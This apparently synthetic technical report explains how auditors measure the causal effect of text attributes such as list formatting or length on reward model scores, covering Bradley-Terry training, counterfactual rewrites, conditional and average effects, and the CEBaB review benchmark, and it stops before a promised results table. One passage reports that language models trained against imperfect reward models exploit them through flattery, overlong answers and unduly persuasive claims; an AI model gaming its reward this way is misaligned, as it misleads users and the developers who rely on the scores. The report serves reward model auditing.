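# How the effect of a text attribute on reward varies across prompts and responses

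## Reward models, text attributes and causal effects

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score for how good the response is for that prompt. Developers use these scores to choose among candidate responses, to filter training data and, above all, to train large language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the score stands in for a human reader's judgment, because people could not read everything the language model writes during training.

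A reward model's score depends on many properties of a text. Developers want correctness to raise the score, but length, list formatting or a confident tone may also raise it, whether or not they make the response better. The size and even the direction of their effect can change from one prompt to the next.

### Learning a score from comparisons

Most people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one, so developers collect comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgments on language models. A user asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised the user to check a recent source. The user preferred the second answer.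 The record includes the prompt, both responses and the user's choice, but not the reason for it. The second answer is correct, but it is also longer, more cautious and written in full sentences. A reward model trained on many such pairs could learn to reward any of these properties.

The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from the assumption that every item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and that a judge picks $i$ over $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. If each strength is the exponential of a score, the probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$:

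$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_w)}}{e^{R(x,y_w)}+e^{R(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of winning the comparison. A lead of 1 point raises that probability to about 73%, and a lead of 2 points raises it to about 88%. Each extra point of reward multiplies the odds of winning by $e$, roughly 2.7.

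To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust the parameters to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l))$ over the collected comparisons. This loss is large when the rejected response has the higher score. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of features that the language model has already computed. Liu and colleagues point out that the fit is then a logistic regression on the difference between the features of the two responses.

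As in regression, when two features nearly always occur together, we cannot tell from the data which of them deserves the weight. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of topic and tone. If language models answer work-related questions almost exclusively in a formal tone, comparisons of those answers hold little information about formality itself.

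### What the scores decide

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection. A language model writes $n$ responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the language model itself, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}R(x,y)\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

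Here $\pi$ is the policy, the language model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the same model before this training began. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy trained only to maximize the score may exploit its errors. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) lists known results of such exploitation, including flattery of the user, overlong responses, and answers that convince people more without being more accurate.

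### The arbitrary constant on each prompt

Best-of-n selection and the Bradley–Terry loss both compare responses to the same prompt, and this limits what a score can mean. Suppose two responses to one prompt score 3 and 1. The predicted probability that a judge prefers the first is 88%. Add 100 to both scores and the difference is still 2, so the probability is still 88%. The same holds for any new reward function of the form

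$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y) + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is a constant that may be different for every prompt. $R'$ fits the preference data exactly as well as $R$ does, however much data there is. Statisticians would say that the data identify differences between responses to the same prompt and leave the level of the scores unidentified.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a term $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone. It proves that equivalent functions produce the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy under the objective above. The optimal policy is the same because, on any given prompt, $c(x)$ adds the same amount to every policy's expected score. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a simpler adjustment for InstructGPT, an early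 model trained with RLHF. All scores were shifted by one constant so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero before reinforcement learning started. This shift sets an overall zero point but does not determine a separate constant for each prompt.

In practice, the level of the scores is partly predictable from the prompt. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) predicted the average score that a language model would earn on a prompt before it had written any responses. A linear model on a numerical representation of the prompt explained between 46% and 59% of the variance for one reward model, depending on which of five language models wrote the responses. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested whether this level is useful. They selected the top-scoring 30% of a pool of responses to many prompts,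 first with raw scores and then after subtracting from each score the mean score of separate reference responses to the same prompt. The subtraction didn't change how responses to the same prompt ranked against each other, but it made the selected responses less helpful for all six open reward models in the main test, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale.

So the level can carry information about quality, although standard preference training doesn't guarantee this. A study of attributes doesn't need the level, because subtracting one score from another on the same prompt removes $c(x)$. Comparisons between reward models need more care. Each model has its own scale, so a gap of 2 points in one need not match a gap of 2 points in another (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026, *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*).

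### Attributes and potential responses

An attribute is a describable property of a response, such as "contains a list" or "has a confident tone", together with a rule for deciding whether a response has it. It is coded as 1 if present and 0 if absent, so graded properties such as length need a cut-off. The rule may also depend on the prompt. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) observe in *RATE* that a recipe can be a helpful reply to a question about cooking but an unhelpful one to a question about history.

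What does an attribute do to the score? The natural answer is a comparison between two versions of one response, alike in everything except the attribute. Call them $y(1)$, the version with the attribute, and $y(0)$, the version without it. These are the potential responses. The name follows the potential outcomes of causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with questions of the form "what would have happened if". The average effect of the attribute is the mean difference in reward between the two versions over an evaluation set of prompts and responses:

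$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y(1)) - R(x,y(0))\big]$$

Both scores in each difference belong to the same prompt, so the arbitrary constant cancels.

A dataset normally contains only one of the two versions of a response. Medicine has a harder form of this problem, since a patient either took the drug or did not, and no one can observe the other outcome. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe human preference data in the same way, with the pair of texts as the treatment, the annotator's choice as the outcome, and the choices that annotator would have made between other texts as unobserved. The problem is easier to solve with a reward model because it can score any text at any time, and someone can write the missing version of the response.

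### Why auditors rewrite responses

A cheaper method is tempting. An auditor could label the responses in an existing dataset, average the scores of those that have the attribute, average the scores of those that lack it, and subtract. With $A$ for the attribute label, this simple comparison breaks into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid A=1]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid A=0] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[R(x,y(1))-R(x,y(0))\mid A=1]}_{\text{effect of the attribute}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[R(x,y(0))\mid A=1]-\mathbb{E}[R(x,y(0))\mid A=0]}_{\text{everything else}}$$

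The first part is the causal effect of the attribute, averaged over the responses that have it. The second part, the confounding bias, is the difference between the average score those responses would have had without the attribute and the average score of the responses that never had it. If the two groups differ in any other property that affects the score, this bias is generally not zero, and a larger dataset does not shrink it.

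Reber and colleagues built a test case in which the right answer was known in advance. They took film reviews from IMDB and added typos only to those that began with a vowel. The first letter of a review should not affect its reward, so the effect of "starts with a vowel" should be about zero. The simple comparison instead produced a negative effect, which grew as they added more typos. One misspelled review that began with a vowel scored −7.6. With the spelling corrected, it scored −5.6 whether or not the corrected text began with a vowel, so the two-point difference came from the typos.

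The arbitrary constant $c(x)$ makes the simple comparison even less reliable. Lists are common in answers to some prompts and rare in answers to others, so responses with and without lists often belong to different prompts. The comparison then includes differences in $c(x)$ between those prompts, which preference training does not determine.

Auditors therefore create the missing version by giving the response to a language model with an instruction such as "Rewrite this response to express negative sentiment and change nothing else". The result, called a counterfactual rewrite, differs from the original in one attribute and as little else as possible. Auditors then score both versions. The wording of the instruction matters because "more helpful" and "more helpful, with additional relevant information" lead to different edits, so auditors in effect measure two different attributes.

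Rewriters also make changes that nobody requested. In the film-review experiment, the language model corrected the typos while changing the opening word. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite each response twice and compare the two rewrites, so that edits common to both cancel out. Wang and colleagues ask for minimal edits that preserve length and content, and they avoid attributes that would require a major revision. They also use rewriters from three companies, reasoning that an effect that appears with all three is less likely to be caused by a single rewriter.

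Reber and colleagues tested several leading reward models of the time, as well as constructed cases. In the real models, too, the method mattered: the simple comparison gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than their rewriting method did. They suggest that some of the well-known "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of the simple comparison.

### An average of almost zero

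Even an accurately measured average effect can differ greatly from the effect on a particular kind of prompt. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of list formatting on Skywork-V2-8B, which was then the top model on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. Over 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets, adding a list changed the reward by 0.02 on average, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.14. Over 64 prompts that asked for a how-to guide to an everyday task, the average was 2.30 ± 0.28. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 2.30 means odds of about ten to one in favour of the version with the list.

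The how-to prompts were a separate, synthetic set, not part of the 512, so the two numbers do not prove that lists lower the reward on other prompts. However, a near-zero average could hide such an effect. If how-to requests with an effect of 2.30 made up a tenth of a mixed set with an average effect of 0.02, lists would have to lower the reward by about 0.23 on average across the remaining prompts. The average could also be near zero because the set contained hardly any how-to requests and lists had no effect on the other prompts.

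A list often suits a set of instructions, so the 2.30 is not a fault in itself. To judge it, a developer would need to know how much a list improves that kind of answer for readers. But a developer who had seen only the 0.02 would naturally conclude that lists make no difference to Skywork-V2-8B, and would not think to ask. The 0.02 does not show on which prompts lists raise the score and on which they lower it, or how a language model trained on those scores will answer someone who asks how to descale a kettle.

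## Individual, conditional and average effects

For Skywork-V2-8B, the effect of a list on the reward for a single response to a single prompt averages 0.02 over a broad mix of prompts and 2.30 over how-to requests.

### From one response to a whole evaluation set

Take a prompt $x_i$ and one response to it in two versions, $y_i(1)$ with the attribute and $y_i(0)$ without it. The individual effect is the difference between their scores:

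$$\tau_i = R(x_i,y_i(1)) - R(x_i,y_i(0))$$

The effect $\tau_i$ is always the score with the attribute minus the score without it. If an answer scores 1.2 points more with a list than without one, $\tau_i$ is 1.2, whether the auditor added the list or removed it. Researchers who explain text classifiers use a closely related quantity, the individual causal concept effect, as in *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark of restaurant reviews.

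A prompt has many possible responses, and a list may suit some of them better than others. The prompt-level effect is the mean of the individual effects over responses to one prompt:

$$\tau(x) = \mathbb{E}[\tau_i \mid x_i = x]$$

This mean depends on where the responses come from. Auditors would usually sample them from the reference policy. Another language model would write different responses to the same prompt, so the prompt-level effect could change even if the reward model stayed the same.

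Next come groups. Let $V$ be a feature such as the type of task, the language of the prompt, or whether the facts in the response are correct. The conditional effect is the mean of the individual effects among cases that share a value of $V$, and the average effect is the mean of the conditional effects, weighted by the size of each group:

$$\tau(v) = \mathbb{E}[\tau_i \mid V = v], \qquad \bar\tau = \mathbb{E}[\tau_i] = \sum_v P(V=v)\,\tau(v)$$

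If $V$ depends only on the prompt, each conditional effect is also an average of prompt-level effects. If $V$ describes the response, two responses to one prompt can fall into different groups, so the auditor has to average the individual effects directly.

Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, treat average and conditional effects as one family, in which the analyst chooses how much information $V$ to condition on. If $V$ contains no information, the result is the average effect. Adding information preserves more of the differences between cases but makes the effect harder to estimate. A conditional effect is still a mean no matter how detailed $V$ is, and two responses that share every recorded feature can have different individual effects.

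An average effect can also depend on how prompts are weighted. If an evaluation set holds ten responses to some prompts and one response to others, a mean over responses gives each prompt in the first group ten times the weight of a prompt in the second. A mean over prompt-level effects gives every prompt the same weight. Both are legitimate average effects.

Because the weights are positive and add up to 1, an attribute that raises the reward in every group must also raise it on average. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) uses this identity to show that causal effects cannot exhibit Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses in the combined data. The paradox can still occur in a simple comparison of labelled responses. However, the average effect can be positive even when the effect is negative in most groups.

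A group with high scores does not necessarily have large effects. On HelpSteer2, a set of prompts with human-rated responses, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated that 34% to 64% of the variance in the scores of six open reward models lay between prompts. These differences in level cancel in $\tau_i$. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar consider a reward that is the sum of one term for the prompt and one for the features of the response. The prompt term then drops out of every comparison, and the attribute has the same effect on every type of prompt. They argue that real rewards rarely have this form because the ideal conciseness, for instance, differs between a summary and a piece of creative writing.

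### An example with 1,000 prompts

Suppose an evaluation set has 1,000 prompts with one response each. On 100 how-to requests, a list adds 2.0 points to the reward. On the other 900 prompts, a list costs 0.2 points. The average effect is

$$\bar\tau = 0.1 \times 2.0 + 0.9 \times (-0.2) = 0.20 - 0.18 = 0.02$$

Lists lower the reward a little on nine prompts out of ten, but they raise it so much on the rest that the average effect is slightly positive.

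The average effect also depends on the mix of prompts. If how-to requests made up 20% of the set, the average would be 0.24, and if they made up 5%, it would be −0.09. The reward model is the same in all three cases, so an auditor who reports an average effect should also report which prompts went into it.

How far do the groups lie from the average? How-to requests are 1.98 points above it and the other prompts 0.22 below it. Weighting the squared distances by group size gives the between-group variance:

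$$0.1 \times 1.98^2 + 0.9 \times (-0.22)^2 = 0.4356$$

Its square root, the between-group standard deviation, is 0.66 points. That is 33 times the average effect.

### Splitting the variance

So far every response in a group has had the same effect. In practice individual effects also vary within groups, and the total variance is the sum of the two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\tau_i) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(\tau(V)\big)}_{\text{between groups}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(\tau_i \mid V)\big]}_{\text{within groups}}$$

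Suppose the individual effects within each group of the example have a standard deviation of 0.5 (a variance of 0.25). The total variance is then 0.4356 + 0.25 = 0.6856, and the distinction between how-to requests and other prompts explains 64% of it. The remaining 36% still matters, because if the effects in the larger group follow a normal distribution around −0.2, a list raises the reward for about a third of the responses in that group.

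When $V$ depends only on the prompt, the within-group variance splits again into differences between prompts of the same type and differences between responses to the same prompt. For example, a within-group variance of 0.25 could consist of 0.16 from prompts and 0.09 from responses. An auditor who knew the exact average effect for every prompt would then still leave 13% of the total variance unexplained, because that share comes from the rest of the response.

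Ding, Feller and Miratrix (2016), in *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation*, developed a similar split for randomised experiments. They call the variation that recorded features explain "systematic" and the rest "idiosyncratic", and they define the explained share like the $R^2$ of a regression. In a medical trial, however, nobody can calculate the idiosyncratic part, because each patient shows only one outcome.

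The same trial data can be consistent with different variances of individual effects. Suppose half the patients in a trial go untreated and have outcomes of 0 and 2 in equal numbers, while the treated half have outcomes of 1 and 3 in equal numbers. The treatment may add 1 to everyone's outcome, or it may turn 0 into 3 and 2 into 1, so that half the patients gain 3 and the other half lose 1. The average effect is 1 in both cases, but the variance of the individual effects is 0 in the first and 4 in the second. Ding and colleagues can therefore only bound the idiosyncratic variance, which they do by pairing treated and untreated outcomes in the same order and in the opposite order, as in this example.

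Giving the same patient both treatments in turn doesn't solve the problem either. Ding's textbook gives the example of someone who had a headache yesterday without aspirin and takes aspirin today. Today's headache might have gone away without it, so the person yesterday and the person today are two different cases, each with one outcome missing.

With a reward model, an auditor can score both versions of every response and look at the whole distribution of differences.

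The true counterfactual text, the response exactly as it would have been with only the attribute changed, is not available. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) describes this as the fundamental problem of causal inference as it applies to language models. According to *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023), producing such a text exactly would require knowing the complete process that generated the original and the values of all its variables. Human or machine editors can only approximate the counterfactual text.

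The measured effect is therefore $\tau_i$ plus an error from unintended edits. If these errors average zero within each group, the conditional effects remain correct on average, but the errors increase the variance within groups. In the example, independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 would cut the share of variance that prompt type appears to explain from 64% to 47%. An auditor could easily mistake the added variance for real differences between responses.

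### Responses that already have the attribute

Auditors can also group responses by whether the original had the attribute. Statisticians call the two conditional effects that result the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) and on the untreated (ATU). With $A_i$ for the attribute label of the original response:

$$\text{ATT} = \mathbb{E}[\tau_i \mid A_i = 1], \qquad \text{ATU} = \mathbb{E}[\tau_i \mid A_i = 0]$$

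For lists, the ATT is the average effect of the list on reward among responses that contain one. The ATU is the average effect that adding a list would have on reward among responses without one.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) uses the pay gap between remote and on-site work as an example. The gap was 0.140 log points (about 15%) when averaged over remote jobs and 0.214 log points (about 24%) when averaged over on-site jobs. These gaps can be read as effects only if the jobs compared were otherwise alike. The two averages differ only if the gap varies between types of job and remote work is more common in some types than in others.

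Both conditions are likely to hold for text. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, 60% of the how-to answers might already contain a list, compared with 10% of the other answers.

| | With a list | Without a list | Effect of a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| How-to requests | 60 | 40 | +2.0 |
| Other prompts | 90 | 810 | −0.2 |
| Mean effect in the column | +0.68 (ATT) | −0.10 (ATU) | +0.02 (all 1,000) |

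The ATT is clearly positive and the ATU is negative, although the effect on each type of prompt is the same in both columns. They differ because how-to requests, where lists raise the reward, make up only a tenth of the prompts but account for 60 of the 150 existing lists. Random assignment of lists to responses would make the ATT and the ATU both equal the average effect, apart from chance. *Feature selection in stratification estimators of causal effects* (2022) explains this for treatments in general.

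The gap can also arise within one type of prompt. Even if every prompt is a how-to request, a language model may use a list when the content divides naturally into steps and a paragraph when it doesn't. A list might then raise the reward more for the responses that already have one than it would for the others.

Reber and colleagues estimate both the ATT and the ATU for real reward models and warn that the two can differ substantially. They add, citing Kahneman and Tversky, that human preferences are often asymmetric and that those of reward models might be too. This comparison seems misplaced, because Kahneman and Tversky describe an asymmetry between gains and losses, which depends on the direction of a change. A reward model scores each text separately, so the difference in reward between two texts is the same whichever was written first. A true gap between ATT and ATU must therefore come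 from differences between the responses. A measured gap may also come from a rewriter that makes different mistakes when it adds an attribute than when it removes one.

Which average is more useful depends on the planned change. The ATT is more useful to a developer who wants to remove lists from a training set. For reinforcement learning that may introduce new lists, the ATU on the reference policy's responses is more relevant, but it also masks differences between responses. In the table, the ATU is −0.10, yet adding a list would raise the reward by 2.0 points for each of 40 of the 850 responses without one.

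### Features that can define a group

The variable $V$ must be something that the attribute doesn't change. The type of task meets this condition, since adding a list to an answer doesn't change the question. The final length of a response often doesn't meet it, since adding a list can change the length.

Suppose the attribute is added detail, in the form of 150 more words of explanation, and that one answer to a prompt is thin while another answer to the same prompt is thorough.

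| | Words without added detail | Reward | Words with added detail | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin answer | 100 | 1 | 250 | 2 |
| Thorough answer | 250 | 4 | 400 | 5 |

Added detail raises the reward of both answers by 1 point. Suppose an auditor tries to control for length by comparing only texts of 250 words. The only 250-word text with added detail is the thin answer, which scores 2, and the only one without it is the thorough answer, which scores 4. The auditor wrongly concludes that added detail lowers the reward by 2 points.

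The comparison fails because the two 250-word texts are versions of different answers. Ding's textbook describes the same mistake in trials of severe diseases. If a treatment keeps some very weak patients alive, survivors in the treated group will be weaker on average than those in the control group, and comparing survivors will make the treatment look worse than it is.

*Post-treatment problems* (2025) distinguishes two ways that conditioning on a consequence of the treatment distorts the estimated effect. First, it removes whatever part of the effect works through that consequence. For example, if the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, part of the benefit of added detail comes from length, and comparing answers of equal length removes that part. Second, it can create a spurious association, called collider bias. Both added detail and thoroughness make an answer longer, so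 among answers of equal length, those with added detail tend to be less thorough. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) mentions an extreme case, conditioning on the outcome itself. Among texts that all score 4, those with and without added detail have the same reward by definition, so the estimated effect is zero whatever the true effect is.

Rewrites let an auditor avoid this problem by subtracting the two scores of each answer before forming any groups. The difference is +1 for both answers. But if the auditor then groups these differences by the length of the original, the 250-word group will mix thin answers that arrived with extra detail and thorough answers that arrived without it. Removing the detail from a thin answer would also move it to another group. It is better to group by the length of $y_i(0)$, the version without the attribute, because that length is the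 same whichever version came first. The thin answer then belongs to the 100-word group and the thorough one to the 250-word group.

Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a general form of this idea in 2002, called principal stratification, which Ding's textbook presents. It groups cases by both potential values of the variable, here the text's length with and without the attribute. This is hard in a medical trial because researchers see only one of the two values for each patient, but an auditor with a pair of texts can count the words in both.

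### Choosing a scale

The effects so far are in raw reward points. There are two common alternatives.

One option is to standardise each effect as $\tau_i/s(x_i)$, where $s(x)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards of sampled responses to prompt $x$. An effect of 0.6 points is large on a prompt where most responses score within 0.4 points of each other, but small on one where they differ by 4 points.

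The other is the win probability $\sigma(\tau_i)$, the chance under the Bradley–Terry formula that a judge prefers the version with the attribute. The curve flattens towards the ends. Raising $\tau_i$ from 1 to 2 adds 15 percentage points to the win probability, but raising it from 5 to 6 adds less than half a percentage point.

The choice between these scales can change which group looks worst. In three invented groups of prompts, for example, lists make no difference to human readers, so any reward for a list is a fault.

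| Prompts | Effect of a list | Mean effect in points | Spread $s(x)$ | Mean standardised effect | Mean win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel advice | +1.5 on all | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.75 | **82%** |
| Factual questions | +0.6 on all | 0.6 | 0.4 | **1.50** | 65% |
| Coding questions | +5.0 on 40%, −0.5 on 60% | **1.7** | 4.0 | 0.43 | 62% |

Coding questions have the largest average effect in raw points because a minority of very large effects pulls up the mean. Travel advice has the largest in win probability, where those very large effects count for much less because a 5-point difference already makes a win almost certain. After standardisation, factual questions have the largest, because their modest effect is large compared with the other differences between responses.

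Converting effects to win probabilities can even change which version the average favours. In the 1,000-prompt example, the version with a list has a win probability of 88% on how-to requests and 45% on the others. The mean win probability is 49.3%, slightly against lists, but the mean effect is 0.02 points, slightly in favour of them. Converting that mean effect gives $\sigma(0.02)$, or 50.5%. To get an average win probability, an auditor needs to convert each individual effect before averaging.

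In medical statistics, whether a treatment's effect varies between groups can depend on how it is measured. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) discusses a treatment for high blood pressure that multiplies the five-year risk of a stroke by 0.6, both in patients with a low initial risk and in those with a higher one. The risk ratio is therefore the same in both groups, but the treatment prevents 6 strokes per 1,000 patients in the low-risk group and 80 in the other. Some measures also can't simply be averaged across groups to get the effect in the whole population. Doctors would have to treat 167 low-risk patients or 13 higher-risk patients to prevent one stroke. Although the two groups are of similar size, the figure for all patients together is 22, far below the midpoint of 90. *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification* (2021) adds that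 when effects are measured as risk ratios, the group with the larger effect may depend on whether researchers count deaths or recoveries.

For a single reward model, raw points are a sensible default. Group effects can be averaged directly to get the overall effect, and the standard training objective uses the reward in the same units. Comparing reward models requires some standardisation because, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out, multiplying every score by a constant $c$ multiplies the variance by $c^2$. One divisor for each reward model is enough, and it leaves the order of the groups unchanged. Reber and colleagues use Cohen's d, a mean difference divided by a standard deviation.

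Dividing separately on every prompt makes more sense if the training method does the same. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their mean score from each score, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the scores. With rewards of 0 or 1, this gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates a weight of about 4.6 for a prompt that the model solves 5% or 95% of the time, compared with 2 for one it solves half the time. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) extends the analysis to Bradley–Terry reward models, where the extra weight goes to prompts whose scores are close together. Under GRPO, the 0.6 points on factual questions could therefore matter more than the 1.5 points on travel advice.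 But when scores are close together, much of the difference may be noise. In the 2025 paper's experiments with a Bradley–Terry reward, removing the division improved the quality and diversity of the responses.

Win probabilities are the easiest to compare with human choices. If readers prefer the version with a list in 55% of comparisons and the reward model implies 88%, the two numbers are on the same scale, so there is no need to convert readers' preferences into reward points.

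## Individual concept effects in research on explaining NLP models

Research on explaining classifiers provides a definition of the individual effect and a set of hand-edited texts for testing estimates of it. A classifier assigns its input to a category, for example by predicting a restaurant review's star rating. Researchers in this field usually use the term "concepts" for what this report calls attributes.

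### From average to individual effects

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined an average effect for image classifiers. For a classifier $f$, an image $I$ and a concept $C$ that is either present or absent, the causal concept effect is

$$\text{CaCE}(C,f) = \mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid do(C=0)]$$

The notation $do(C=1)$ means putting the concept into every image and changing nothing else. This can give a different answer from selecting the images that already contain the concept.

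Goyal and colleagues showed the difference with pictures of a single coloured bar. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using data in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. When they changed only the colour of a bar, the network's prediction stayed the same in every pair of images, so the CaCE of colour was zero without opposite effects cancelling out. TCAV, an explanation method that relies on correlations, still gave colour an importance score of 1.0.

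*CEBaB* applies the idea to text and to single examples. Let $u$ stand for one visit to a restaurant, including everything about the diner that shaped the review, and let $x_u^{c}$ be the review in which the concept has the value $c$. The individual causal concept effect (ICaCE) of changing that value to $c'$ is

$$\text{ICaCE}(x_u^{c},c') = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{N}(x)\mid do(C=c',\,U=u)\big] - \mathcal{N}(x_u^{c})$$

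where $\mathcal{N}$ is the classifier's output. The expectation is there because the same visit could have led to many different reviews. Nobody can observe them all, so the empirical version uses one edited review in their place:

$$\widehat{\text{ICaCE}}(x_u^{c},x_u^{c'}) = \mathcal{N}(x_u^{c'}) - \mathcal{N}(x_u^{c})$$

The difference is measured from the original value to the new one, so changing the food from good to bad gives the opposite sign from changing it from bad to good.

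### One review and its edits

CEBaB contains 15,089 texts, made up of 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and edited versions of them. Crowdworkers were asked to change one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise) to positive, negative or unknown, which means that the review does not express a view on it, and to keep everything else the same. Five people labelled the aspects in each text, and five people gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the requested change.

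A toy example in *CEBaB* shows the design. The original review reads "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" and has four stars.

| Edit | Stars | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Food becomes negative (terrible lobster) | 2 | −2 |
| Food becomes unknown (no mention of lobster) | 3 | −1 |
| Ambiance becomes negative (lousy decor) | 3 | −1 |
| Ambiance becomes unknown | 3 | −1 |
| Service becomes positive (friendly waiter) | 5 | +1 |
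| Service becomes unknown | 5 | +1 |
| Noise becomes positive (excellent music) | 4 | 0 |
| Noise becomes negative | 3 | −1 |

Two reviews from the dataset show how much the effect of comments about food can depend on the rest of the text. One review called the food disgusting but praised the friendly staff. Removing the complaints about food left only the praise, and the rating rose from 2 to 5. Such edits add 1.37 stars on average. Another reviewer liked the restaurant a lot and found the chicken great. Removing the comment about the chicken left the rating at 5, although removing praise for food lowers the rating by 1.02 stars on average.

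The strength of the edit matters too. In a review that complained of terrible service, an editor changed "average" food to "above average", and the rating rose from 2 to 3. In another, which complained of a 45-minute wait, an editor turned a flavourless, rubbery pasta dish into a well-cooked one, and the rating rose from 1 to 3. CEBaB codes both edits as changing the food from negative to positive, so the difference between +1 and +2 may come from the strength of the edit and not from the rest of the review.

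The averages also depend on which reviews they cover. For any one review, the effects of changing food from negative to unknown and then from unknown to positive must add up to the effect of changing it from negative to positive. The average effects of food on human ratings don't add up this way, because the three averages come from different sets of edited pairs. The two steps total 1.37 + 1.02 = 2.39 stars, but the average for the full change is 1.84.

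Because people rated the same texts that the classifier scored, CEBaB allows an early version of the comparison between a model's effect and a reference effect. For a BERT classifier, changing an aspect from negative to positive had these average effects:

| Aspect | Effect on human ratings | Effect on the classifier's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
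| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

*CEBaB* describes the two sets of numbers as well aligned. The order is the same, but the classifier responded about 45% more strongly to service than the human raters did. This comparison is rough because the human averages cover the whole dataset and the classifier's may cover only part of it.

Human editing itself adds some variation. The dataset contains 176 pairs of edits made to the same review with the same goal, and the ratings in most pairs differ by at most one star. A one-star difference is small compared with the effect of food but larger than the average effect of noise.

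### How explanation methods predict an individual effect

Most datasets contain no edited versions, so an explanation method has to predict what an edit would do. CEBaB tests these predictions with the ICaCE-Error, the average distance between the predicted effect and the measured one. If $\mathcal{E}(x_u^{c},c')$ is a method's prediction and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of edited pairs, then

$$\text{ICaCE-Error} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x_u^{c},\,x_u^{c'})\in\mathcal{D}} \text{Dist}\Big(\widehat{\text{ICaCE}}(x_u^{c},x_u^{c'}),\; \mathcal{E}(x_u^{c},c')\Big)$$

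The classifier outputs a probability for each of the five star ratings, so each effect is a list of five numbers. Of the three versions of the distance, cosine distance compares only the direction of the two effects, the norm difference compares only their size, and L2 distance reflects both.

The simplest baseline is the approximate counterfactual. To predict how bad food would change the classifier's output for the lobster review, it uses another real review that criticises the food and the service, praises the decor and doesn't mention noise. It then subtracts the classifier's output for the lobster review from the output for the other review.

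The conditional expectation predicts the same effect for every review. It takes the average output for reviews that are negative about the food and subtracts the average output for reviews that are positive about it. This is the same method as the simple comparison of labelled responses, so it has the same confounding bias. Even without the bias, a single prediction can't be right for every review if the individual effects differ.

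The S-learner fits a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output from the four aspect labels. It then changes the food label, predicts again and takes the difference between the two predictions. Two reviews with the same labels always receive the same prediction, so the S-learner estimates an effect conditional on the labels rather than an effect for each individual review. A plain logistic regression has no terms for combinations of aspects, so its predicted effect of food varies only because the probability curve flattens towards 0 and 1.

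The other methods work inside the classifier. TCAV measures how sensitive the output is to a direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the concept. ConceptSHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the concepts. INLP and CausaLM try to erase a concept from the representation and record how the output changes. For the BERT classifier with five star ratings, *CEBaB* reports these errors (lower is better):

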